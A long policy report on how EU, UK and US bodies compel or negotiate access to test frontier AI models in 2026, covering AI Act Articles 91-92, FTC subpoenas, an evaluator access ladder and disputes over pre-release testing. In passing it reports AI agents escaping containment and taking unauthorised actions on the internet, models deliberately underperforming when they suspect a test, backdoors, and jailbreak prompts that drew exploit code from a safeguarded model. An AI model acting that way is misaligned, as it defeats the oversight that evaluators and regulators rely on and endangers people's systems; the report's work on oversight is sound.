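The first argument for Article 91 is that it reaches more companies than voluntary testing does. A provider with a general-purpose model on the EU market has to answer, whether or not it has signed the Code or wants a government to examine its models. The August requests went to more than 30 companies on three continents, whereas CAISI had agreements with five developers that May. Most of these companies are probably well behind the frontier, but the requests can reach a company that would never volunteer for a test.

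The Commission has less power over some developers and models. A developer with no office, staff or sales in Europe may ignore a fine. The Act's duties may not cover a model that its developer keeps off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Commission can't yet enforce the rules against older models, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports.

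Speed is a bigger problem. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July 2026. The Commission sent its questions about the incidents in October and was still assessing the replies on 6 December, so about five months will have passed before any formal proceedings open, and preliminary findings come later still. OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra by September, before the questions went out. Testing can be much quicker, as AISI's work on Mythos Preview showed. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators in other fields use to make slow companies respond faster, but sets no rate for them.

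The EU's record with online platforms suggests that this pace is normal. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect in 2023, then against TikTok, Meta and others, but that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the cases still did some good, because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality began to take it more seriously. A similar effect on AI developers is plausible, and the rush of training-data summaries around 2 August is consistent with it.

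The delay also matters less for some questions. An answer about what a particular model can do may be out of date by the time an official reads it. But a company's arrangements for guarding model weights, containing agents and handling outside advice can last through several models, so a reply that arrives three months late can still describe current practice. Most of August's questions were about arrangements like these.

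### Whether the answers are honest and the questions good

Article 91 also gives companies a reason to tell the truth. A developer that intentionally or negligently leaves something embarrassing out of a formal reply risks 3% of its turnover, whereas the same omission from a blog post risks its reputation.

The usual objection is that the answers are written by lawyers, whose job is to disclose only what the question requires, and a technical question leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Suppose the company must report every instance in which a model "breached containment", and an agent has reached the internet through a connection that an engineer left open by mistake. A safety researcher would probably want to know about this, but a lawyer might leave it out, arguing that the agent used the access it had and so there was no containment to breach. The Commission would then have to show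 that the company had been at least negligent in reading the question that way.

It would also have to find out about the agent. A reader with no other source can't tell an incomplete answer from a complete one, so the threat of a fine works best when a company believes that someone else may talk. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, which could give it other sources. In the summer's cases, the organisations that the agents broke into could also contradict an incomplete account.

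The final argument for Article 91 is that it lets regulators obtain facts that no test can show. An experiment can show whether a model can escape from a test environment, but not how often it has escaped from its developer's own test environment or whether the developer changed anything afterwards. That information can come only from the company's records and staff, and in a voluntary system the company decides what to share.

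But officials have to know what to ask for, which takes staff who understand how developers work. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Forty people would be a small team to read long filings, hold regular dialogues and prepare questions that lawyers at dozens of companies can't easily sidestep.

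The Scientific Panel helps to make up for this, and the October questions are the best evidence that it can. A regulator also needs to know only that breaches happen to ask an open question such as "list every breach". Problems that nobody outside the company suspects are harder to uncover. If a developer's monitoring system has been failing for months on one type of task, the developer will probably answer a general question about monitoring by describing how the system is supposed to work. Someone who has run long experiments on the model is more likely to know which follow-up question to ask, so the EU's lack of early testing experience also weakens its requests for information.

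### American subpoenas under consumer law

The American federal government can also compel disclosure, but through an agency that was not designed for AI. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC had begun its investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

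The FTC is relying on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices. Its subject overlaps with the AI Office's, but the AI Office's legal question is whether a provider assessed and reduced the risks of its model, while the FTC's is, roughly, whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly. A developer that openly warned that its agents might escape could have a fairly good defense against a deception claim and still have failed to manage the risk. A developer that promised secure testing but did not provide it would have more to fear from the FTC.

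Testimony is one advantage of the American approach. Article 91 covers documents and information, which a company can revise before sending. An executive who testifies has to answer follow-up questions on the spot, and a lawyer can prepare the witness but can't write every answer. This partly addresses the objection about lawyers.

The European power is stronger in other respects. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, whereas the Commission can impose a fine itself, subject to review afterwards. The AI Office can also check a signatory's reply against the Model Report it already holds. The FTC has no such confidential file and must rely largely on public statements and whatever it obtains through its own demands.

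The FTC's investigation may make CAISI's work harder, because CAISI depends on the goodwill of the same companies. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant expense and changes to how it designs its models. A developer in that position has reason to be careful about what it volunteers to any other part of the American government.

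## Getting access to the model itself

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model as well as information about it. By early December, there was no public sign that it had demanded access. CAISI, which can't demand either, had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

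### How a European evaluation would start

The Commission's power comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. The AI Office may test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is meeting its obligations, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, such as a frontier model's suspected skill at hacking, without asking the provider any questions first.

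In either case the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Board has no veto, but consulting it takes some time. Before asking for access, the office can also choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This can help testers avoid spending days on things the provider has already tried.

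A request for access must contain much the same details as a request for information, and refusing access carries the same maximum fine. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The Commission wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that the provider had broken any other rule.

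The Scientific Panel can push the AI Office towards an evaluation by sending it a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

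Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs approval from a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. Asking the Commission to send a request for information requires only one third, or 20 members. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, test the model or order the provider to act, or else close the alert. If it asks the panel for more material, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it.

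An alert therefore requires the Commission to make a decision, but not to test the model. Even so, the Commission would find it awkward to dismiss a warning from most of the scientists it had chosen. The panel is not publicly known to have issued an alert, although it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the Commission, the members also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and how well people can still monitor models.

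### Who would test, and with what

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which also governs fines, sets out the detailed rules. If the Commission doesn't test a model itself, it can find independent experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. This is probably fastest, because the Commission has already vetted them and they have signed confidentiality declarations.

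Independence may be the hardest condition to meet. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contract the expert has had with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. But the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models usually gained it by working with developers, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude some of the most capable testers. The Commission has some room for judgement, because the regulation doesn't make these contracts an automatic bar. A provider that dislikes an appointment can object in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

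The Act mentions access through an API (the interface that lets other software send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation goes further. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, for access to the machines that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and isn't limited to that. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Without such a minimum, a provider could technically comply with a request but offer a connection so slow that a test of several thousand attempts would take months.

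The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do. Developers normally keep records of how people use their models. If they did so during an official evaluation, they would learn which dangers the regulator suspected, and they could train the next model to do well on the same questions. A voluntary tester can ask for the same privacy but cannot require it.

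The provider's secrets also need protection, so experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check that they have adequate security before appointing them. These safeguards are probably enough for documents, but weights are riskier to share because a copy in Brussels would give spies another target. The Commission can avoid this risk by testing on the provider's own machines, which the regulation also allows. A developer faced with a demand for its weights will almost certainly suggest that instead.

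### Models that are not yet on the European market

When the powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the Commission could now demand to evaluate models "before regional release". The wording of the Act doesn't support this as a general rule. Article 2(8), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model is on the market or in service. Article 92 applies only to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the same exemption. A developer that received a demand for a model still in development could reply that the law did not yet cover it.

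Two provisions give some support to the opposite view. Providers must notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model while they are still training it, so at least one duty applies before release, but notification doesn't give the Commission access to the model. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, the Commission needs a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act, as well as a risk of serious damage. And an implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the Act, so it can't extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out.

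Models that a company uses internally are the most disputed case. After weighing the arguments on both sides, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls their position an "open question". This matters in practice because internal use can last a long time. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under the Commission's guidelines on internal use, a developer might have to give regulators access to an unreleased model if it runs part of a service that Europeans use, but probably not if it only helps the developer's researchers. No court has ruled on either case.

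The Future of Life Institute suggests that the Act could also apply to a model sold only outside Europe if another company built it into a product and sold that product in the EU, but adds that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

On the best reading, the Commission's power begins when a model reaches the EU market, though there is some uncertainty about internal use. In the weeks before a launch, the EU, like Britain and the United States, has to ask developers for access.

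No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known to have followed the information requests described by Mätzler. But after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The Commission's legal power to demand access to a version depends largely on whether that version is available there. ENISA tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra using access that the developers had agreed to give.

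### What the British and American agreements provide

The American terms are public only in outline. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the five developers that had signed by May 2026, had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It also reported that every major US frontier developer now took part, which is true only if Meta isn't counted as one.

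CAISI can test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do joint research with the developer. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so access to these versions is apparently not guaranteed. Staff from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge, such as how a hostile state attacks power grids, to build more realistic tests than a company could build itself.

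NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no list of things a developer must hand over, and no right to delay a release. It describes the result of the work as "voluntary product improvements". If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and warn the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do.

Most of what is public about the British terms comes from developers' accounts of particular tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) collects many of these. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of the filters that screen dangerous requests, details of how the safeguards fitted together, a list of known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. This generous access let the institutes look for flaws in the safeguards much more efficiently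 than an ordinary user could. But AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Under the voluntary system, a developer can be very open about the things it wants help with, such as finding weaknesses in its filters, and still give testers too little time to look for problems it hasn't thought of. The EU's regulation allows the Commission to set the depth and duration of access itself, but the Commission has not yet done so.

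### The ladder of access

Access to a model can be divided into six levels, from shallowest to deepest: ordinary queries, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning, fine-tuning, internal workings, and staff and records. If a model fails in all ten attempts to break into a practice server, testers can learn more about why at each level.

With ordinary queries, they learn only that the product didn't break in during those ten attempts. A success would have proved the ability, but a failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused, or that a filter blocked its answer. Companies also limit how many requests a user can send, which may leave too few attempts for reliable statistics.

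At the second level of access, the developer switches off the filters and gives testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model. If this version breaks in six times out of ten, the model already had the skill when the safeguards were on. The difference between the two results shows how much the safeguards reduced the model's success.

If the model still fails, testers can next read its reasoning, the working text that many models write before they answer. The reasoning may show that the model misread an error message, was one step from success when it ran out of time, or suspected a test and underperformed on purpose. This step is useful only to the extent that the reasoning is honest and readable, and OpenAI reported with GPT-6 Astra that reasoning had become harder to monitor.

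Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples chosen by the tester. If the model succeeds after a little training on practice break-ins, the ability was easy to bring out, and an attacker who could fine-tune the model might do the same. If the model still fails, the testers have much better evidence of a real limit. Without fine-tuning, they can only say that they didn't find the ability.

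At around the same level of access, testers can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. By sampling alone, testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but with the probabilities they can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. The method is less useful for long tasks such as a network attack, where a model can succeed in a huge number of ways.

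The fifth rung gives testers access to the model's internal workings. They can examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a request, and change them to see how this affects its behaviour. They can also look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming or has a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently. Backdoors are very hard to find with queries alone, because testers would have to guess the trigger.

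The last level is access to staff and records. An engineer may remember that the model broke into a similar server during training, and the company's own results may show that it succeeds with better tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access and treats it as separate from access to the model, because a tester could have one without the other. It also puts versions without safeguards and custom fine-tuning in this category. Charnock and colleagues instead count versions without safeguards as "black-box" access, the term for testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. So if a company reports only that outsiders had black-box access, readers can't tell whether that included a version without safeguards.

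#### From the 2024 argument to current practice

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because queries can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. By 2025 experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, supported this argument. Attacks that altered a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities and behaviour that queries had missed. In the same year other researchers proposed ways to give outsiders deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and a draft standard called AEF-1 set out minimum conditions for external evaluations.

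Practice has moved more slowly. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports in January 2026 and found no case in which outside evaluators had full access to the internals of a closed frontier model. Research on open models gives good reason to think such access would help, but it doesn't show how much it would help with the largest closed models.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving access. Someone who sees enough of a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture, and malicious people could use a version without safeguards to cause harm. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and that providing fine-tuning and output probabilities is clearly feasible today. Time can also matter more than depth of access. A team with one week can't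 make much use of a thousand pages of internal records and can barely repeat a test that went wrong.

Regulators who arrive after an accident often start with only black-box access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an outside regulator called in after the fact as its typical example of an investigator with this level of access, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more. The Commission's new regulation could change this for models on the EU market, since it covers every level, including the weights and employee-level access.

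The AI Office is now considering the deepest form of access, which it calls "embedded evaluation". Independent evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period, with access like an employee's to its models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The AI Office wants to discuss, among other things, whether these evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their reports. An embedded evaluator might see a model months before its release. If developers accept the idea, the AI Office could learn about models that Article 92 probably doesn't yet allow it to test.

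### Evaluators whom the developer must bring in

The Code of Practice creates a third arrangement, between compelled disclosure and government testing. Developers that sign it must test their systemic-risk models themselves and also have independent external evaluators test them. The developer chooses the evaluators, who don't have to work for a government.

A developer can do without external evaluators for a particular risk in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early enough and could not find anyone suitable, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

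Both exceptions are sensible but could become too wide. The comparison with an earlier model rests largely on the developer's own analysis, and small upgrades can add up. The exception for failed searches depends on what "suitable" means. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model helps with threats such as biological weapons and also protect its secrets, so developers could skip the duty quite often if the standard is demanding, but a loose standard would let in weak evaluators. The AI Office held a workshop on this problem and published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

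Evaluators must also get "appropriate" access, which the Code doesn't define precisely. Charnock and colleagues think the minimum for a frontier model is black-box access that includes versions without safeguards and the model's reasoning, along with basic information about its training and a fuller account of its safeguards. For a model with a big jump in capabilities, they suggest adding fine-tuning and output probabilities. They reserve full access to the internals for the most serious cases, such as deciding whether to release a model at all. This is their interpretation, and the AI Office could adopt a stricter or looser one.

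The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outsiders longer than that, and several tests in 2025 lasted about a week. But during a longer test the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up describing a version that nobody will use.

The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that developers choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if it is financially independent. Under Article 92, the Commission would choose the evaluators. But evaluators under the Code can start work before a model is released, and their results go into the Model Report, so the AI Office can receive evidence that it probably could not have demanded under Article 92 at the time.

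The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to a model after its release, specifically to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to those versions' reasoning, so that someone other than the company keeps looking for problems. Neither duty applies to a developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, so the AI Office would have to rely on its own questions and on Article 92 there.

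### One question, two routes

Suppose officials want to know whether the new model from the earlier example gives real help with a cyberattack. Its developer notifies the Commission on 1 March and releases the model on 1 June. The developer has signed the Code and has agreements with AISI and CAISI. The table's dates after 22 June are estimates, since the law sets no fixed times for those steps. They assume two weeks to consult the Board, two weeks for the developer to provide access, and 20 business days of testing.

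| When | AISI and CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| March to mid-May | Preparation with the developer | Notification, then the developer's safety framework |
| Late May | About a week of testing on a version with reduced safeguards | No test results yet; external evaluators may be at work |
| 1 June | Findings already with the developer; publication possible | Model Report, or an interim version |
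| About 22 June | Further tests on the released model | Full Model Report at the latest |
| Early July | | Commission demands access to the model |
| Mid-August | | First results from the Commission's own evaluation |

"Real help" could mean that the model can carry out an attack by itself. AISI and CAISI can test this in a week because they already have simulated networks and results from earlier models for comparison. Before the launch, they could tell the developer how far the model got, how it compares with the previous model, and how easily they defeated its safeguards. CAISI could also use classified information about real attackers, though it might then be unable to share the result with the AI Office or the public.

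It could also mean that people do better with the model than without it. To find out, testers have to recruit volunteers, give the model to half of them, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. A week is too short for that, so before the launch the institutes would have to infer the answer from how the model performs alone. That is risky, because a model that gets stuck halfway through an attack may still greatly help a person who can do the remaining steps, and one that succeeds alone may add little for an expert who could have carried out the attack anyway.

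The AI Office starts later but with more information. By 22 June it should have the developer's own cyber evaluations and any report from external evaluators. If the evaluators were good and had their 20 days, the AI Office may learn more about the question from the Model Report than AISI did from its week of tests. If the developer used an exception to the external evaluation duty, or the evaluators had only a few days, the AI Office is relying on the developer's opinion of its own model.

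The AI Office can then ask for access on the ground of systemic risk, without first sending questions. With the weights or employee-level access, its testers could fine-tune the model on attacks and check the company's logs for signs that customers have already tried to misuse it. They could also properly compare people with and without the model, though this would delay the result until the autumn. If the AI Office chose the compliance ground instead, it would first have to send questions and find the answers insufficient. Its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were still under review in December, so this would probably add at least two months.

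By mid-August the model would have been on sale for ten weeks, and attackers would have had access to it throughout. The institutes' quick answer is therefore more useful than the Commission's thorough one for deciding whether to release the model. The Commission has an advantage after release because, as the Future of Life Institute explains, Article 93 allows it to require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If AISI reached the same conclusion in May, the developer would still be free to release the model on 1 June.

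## Keeping access when companies or governments change their minds

AISI gets an early answer on the timetable above only if the developer keeps to its agreement and no other government intervenes. In 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's new Mythos models before the June and November launches, but not before the September launch. ENISA waited three months for access to a model that AISI had tested before release.

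### From Mythos Preview to the June export controls

When AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April, no EU body had confirmed any access. Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, so it wasn't refusing to deal with Europe. The Decoder blamed the lack of a European body that could work at the same technical level. AISI had £100 million of public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and could pay above standard government rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but the previous autumn it had struggled to fill senior posts and lost candidates because it hired slowly.

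In May OpenAI offered the EU access to its model for cybersecurity work, while Commission officials were still preparing to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. The same law applied to both companies and the Commission could not yet enforce it against either, so the difference was probably due to the companies' own choices.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company then extended Project Glasswing, its scheme for sharing Mythos models with selected partners, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In June it offered ENISA access.

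On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that AISI, the US government and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

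Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The government acted after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

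Anthropic disputed the danger, as it found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It trained a new filter anyway, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but the department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access to Mythos 5 with the government. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that dictated which companies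 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The September hold and its reversal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a set of US organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American bodies had, and that this was the first time that had happened with a major model. The British government did not criticise Anthropic. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

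ENISA did better that month, though with an older model. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He also said ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. Bloomberg reported that the agency still did not have Mythos 5.1.

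On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models.

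The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI would keep its access before release and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

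Anthropic released the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card and has a section on AISI's testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) covers AISI's work on a pre-release version.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who has confirmed it |
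|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tests Mythos Preview; no EU body confirms access | AISI published its results; ENISA declined to comment |
| May | OpenAI offers the EU its cyber model | Press reports of the offer |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after tests by AISI | Anthropic |
| June | Anthropic offers ENISA access | The Commission confirmed access only in September |
| 12 to 30 June | US export controls on both models | Anthropic; a US official confirmed the letter |
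| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing | Anthropic confirmed the launch and US-only access; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | A Commission spokesman, by name |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | An unnamed US official explained it; an unnamed British official confirmed it |
| 11 and 12 October | Washington reverses the request | A British minister, by name; no public American confirmation at the time |
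| 9 November | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.2 after tests by AISI | Anthropic's system card and AISI |

### Why AISI missed Mythos 5.1

When the story broke, Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. The White House request is the obvious explanation, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) treats it as the cause. This fits Anthropic's statement at launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. But the first public report of the request came more than three weeks after the launch, and it is not clear when the White House made it.

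Some evidence seems to conflict with this account. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, although the official said the policy covered every new frontier model. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had also been able to test Mythos 5 despite the American restrictions on that model. Both tests would fit the policy if American testers had finished with those models early enough for AISI to follow.

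Another possible cause is an accident. In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during the institute's own cyber tests. Anthropic accepted that its security controls were partly to blame, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. The pause could have left AISI without time to test Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't explain why American organisations received the model, unless Anthropic applied the pause more strictly abroad.

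The request is the likelier explanation, though the public evidence doesn't prove it. A British law that bound Anthropic could prevent a repeat if the company made the choice itself. But if the US government made it, Anthropic would face conflicting demands from two governments and would probably obey the American one.

### How a place in the queue can become a ban

The June controls were a legal order, but Politico described the September hold as a request, which the companies could presumably have refused. Refusing the same government would have been hard for Anthropic, which had just spent most of June without its two newest models and still needed American officials to agree before it could offer Mythos to more partners.

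The request put American testing first, which can block British testing without forbidding it. Suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before its launch date. If American testers take all four weeks, AISI gets no access before the public does. The developer could delay the launch to make room, but in a competitive market it has little reason to. Ticong explains that AISI can still find problems after launch, but it misses the period when the developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

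Washington's stated reason deserves some weight. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them endangers anyone whose systems are still unpatched, and every extra organisation with a copy or a login adds some risk of theft or misuse. That supports a short delay while American agencies patch their systems. It is a weaker reason to make AISI miss a launch altogether, because the institute looks for ways around the safeguards that protect American networks from the model's users.

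European law offers limited protection against this, because Article 92 lets the Commission demand a model from Anthropic but does not bind the US government. If an order like June's were in force, Anthropic could not give European officials access without breaking American law. The Commission could fine the company but still would not have the model to test. Sending testers to California wouldn't help either, since the June order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

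Voluntary access can end suddenly, but in June paying customers with contracts also lost access. Under the voluntary system, ministers in London could complain or negotiate, but they had no legal claim to the test that AISI had missed.

### How Britain got its access back

The reversal came 17 days after Politico's report. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, credits Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying. Narayan himself credited King Charles's recent summit of ministers and technology executives. Both accounts attribute the reversal to diplomacy, and the timing supports them.

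The administration may have been moving in that direction anyway. The Straits Times presents the reversal as part of a softer American position on international AI safety, and notes that Trump's resistance to binding requirements appeared to be weakening. Britain also had testing expertise to offer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said when the Mythos 5.1 story broke that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. A government worried about what these models could do to its own networks had a practical reason to want AISI's testers back at work. A country without such an institute would probably find the same lobbying harder.

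In September The Next Web suggested judging the episode by whether Anthropic gave AISI its next frontier model before release. Opus 5.5 came out during the hold, and Kelly counted it as a second model Anthropic had not submitted. AISI did test Mythos 5.2, the first Mythos model after the reversal. This is better evidence than the minister's announcement because it shows that a developer acted on the change.

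It is only one launch, however. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, was blunter in September. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so early testing of American models by foreign institutes can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". AISI recovered its access faster than McBride's argument would suggest, but the October reports describe nothing that would stop the White House from making the same request again.

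A written agreement between the two governments would be harder to reverse than a minister's understanding with the White House. Its most useful term would be that AISI and CAISI receive each model on the same day, so that a long American review would no longer use up Britain's testing time. OpenAI and Anthropic worked this way in 2025, when they gave both institutes access to their safeguards. Washington would still worry about spreading a dangerous model too early, but it could reduce that worry by setting security conditions for AISI's staff and computers.

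### Whether European law got ENISA its access

Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and officials had been negotiating for months. There is no public sign that the access came from the AI Act, or that the AI Office used Article 92 on the agency's behalf. OpenAI made its offer in May, almost three months before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

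A defender of the law can reply that companies negotiate differently when they know a regulator will soon be able to compel them. The dates are consistent with this. The Commission had said in the spring that it would secure access to Mythos after 2 August if necessary, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported ENISA's access less than six weeks after that date. OpenAI also knew that the regulator would soon have this power when it made its offer in May.

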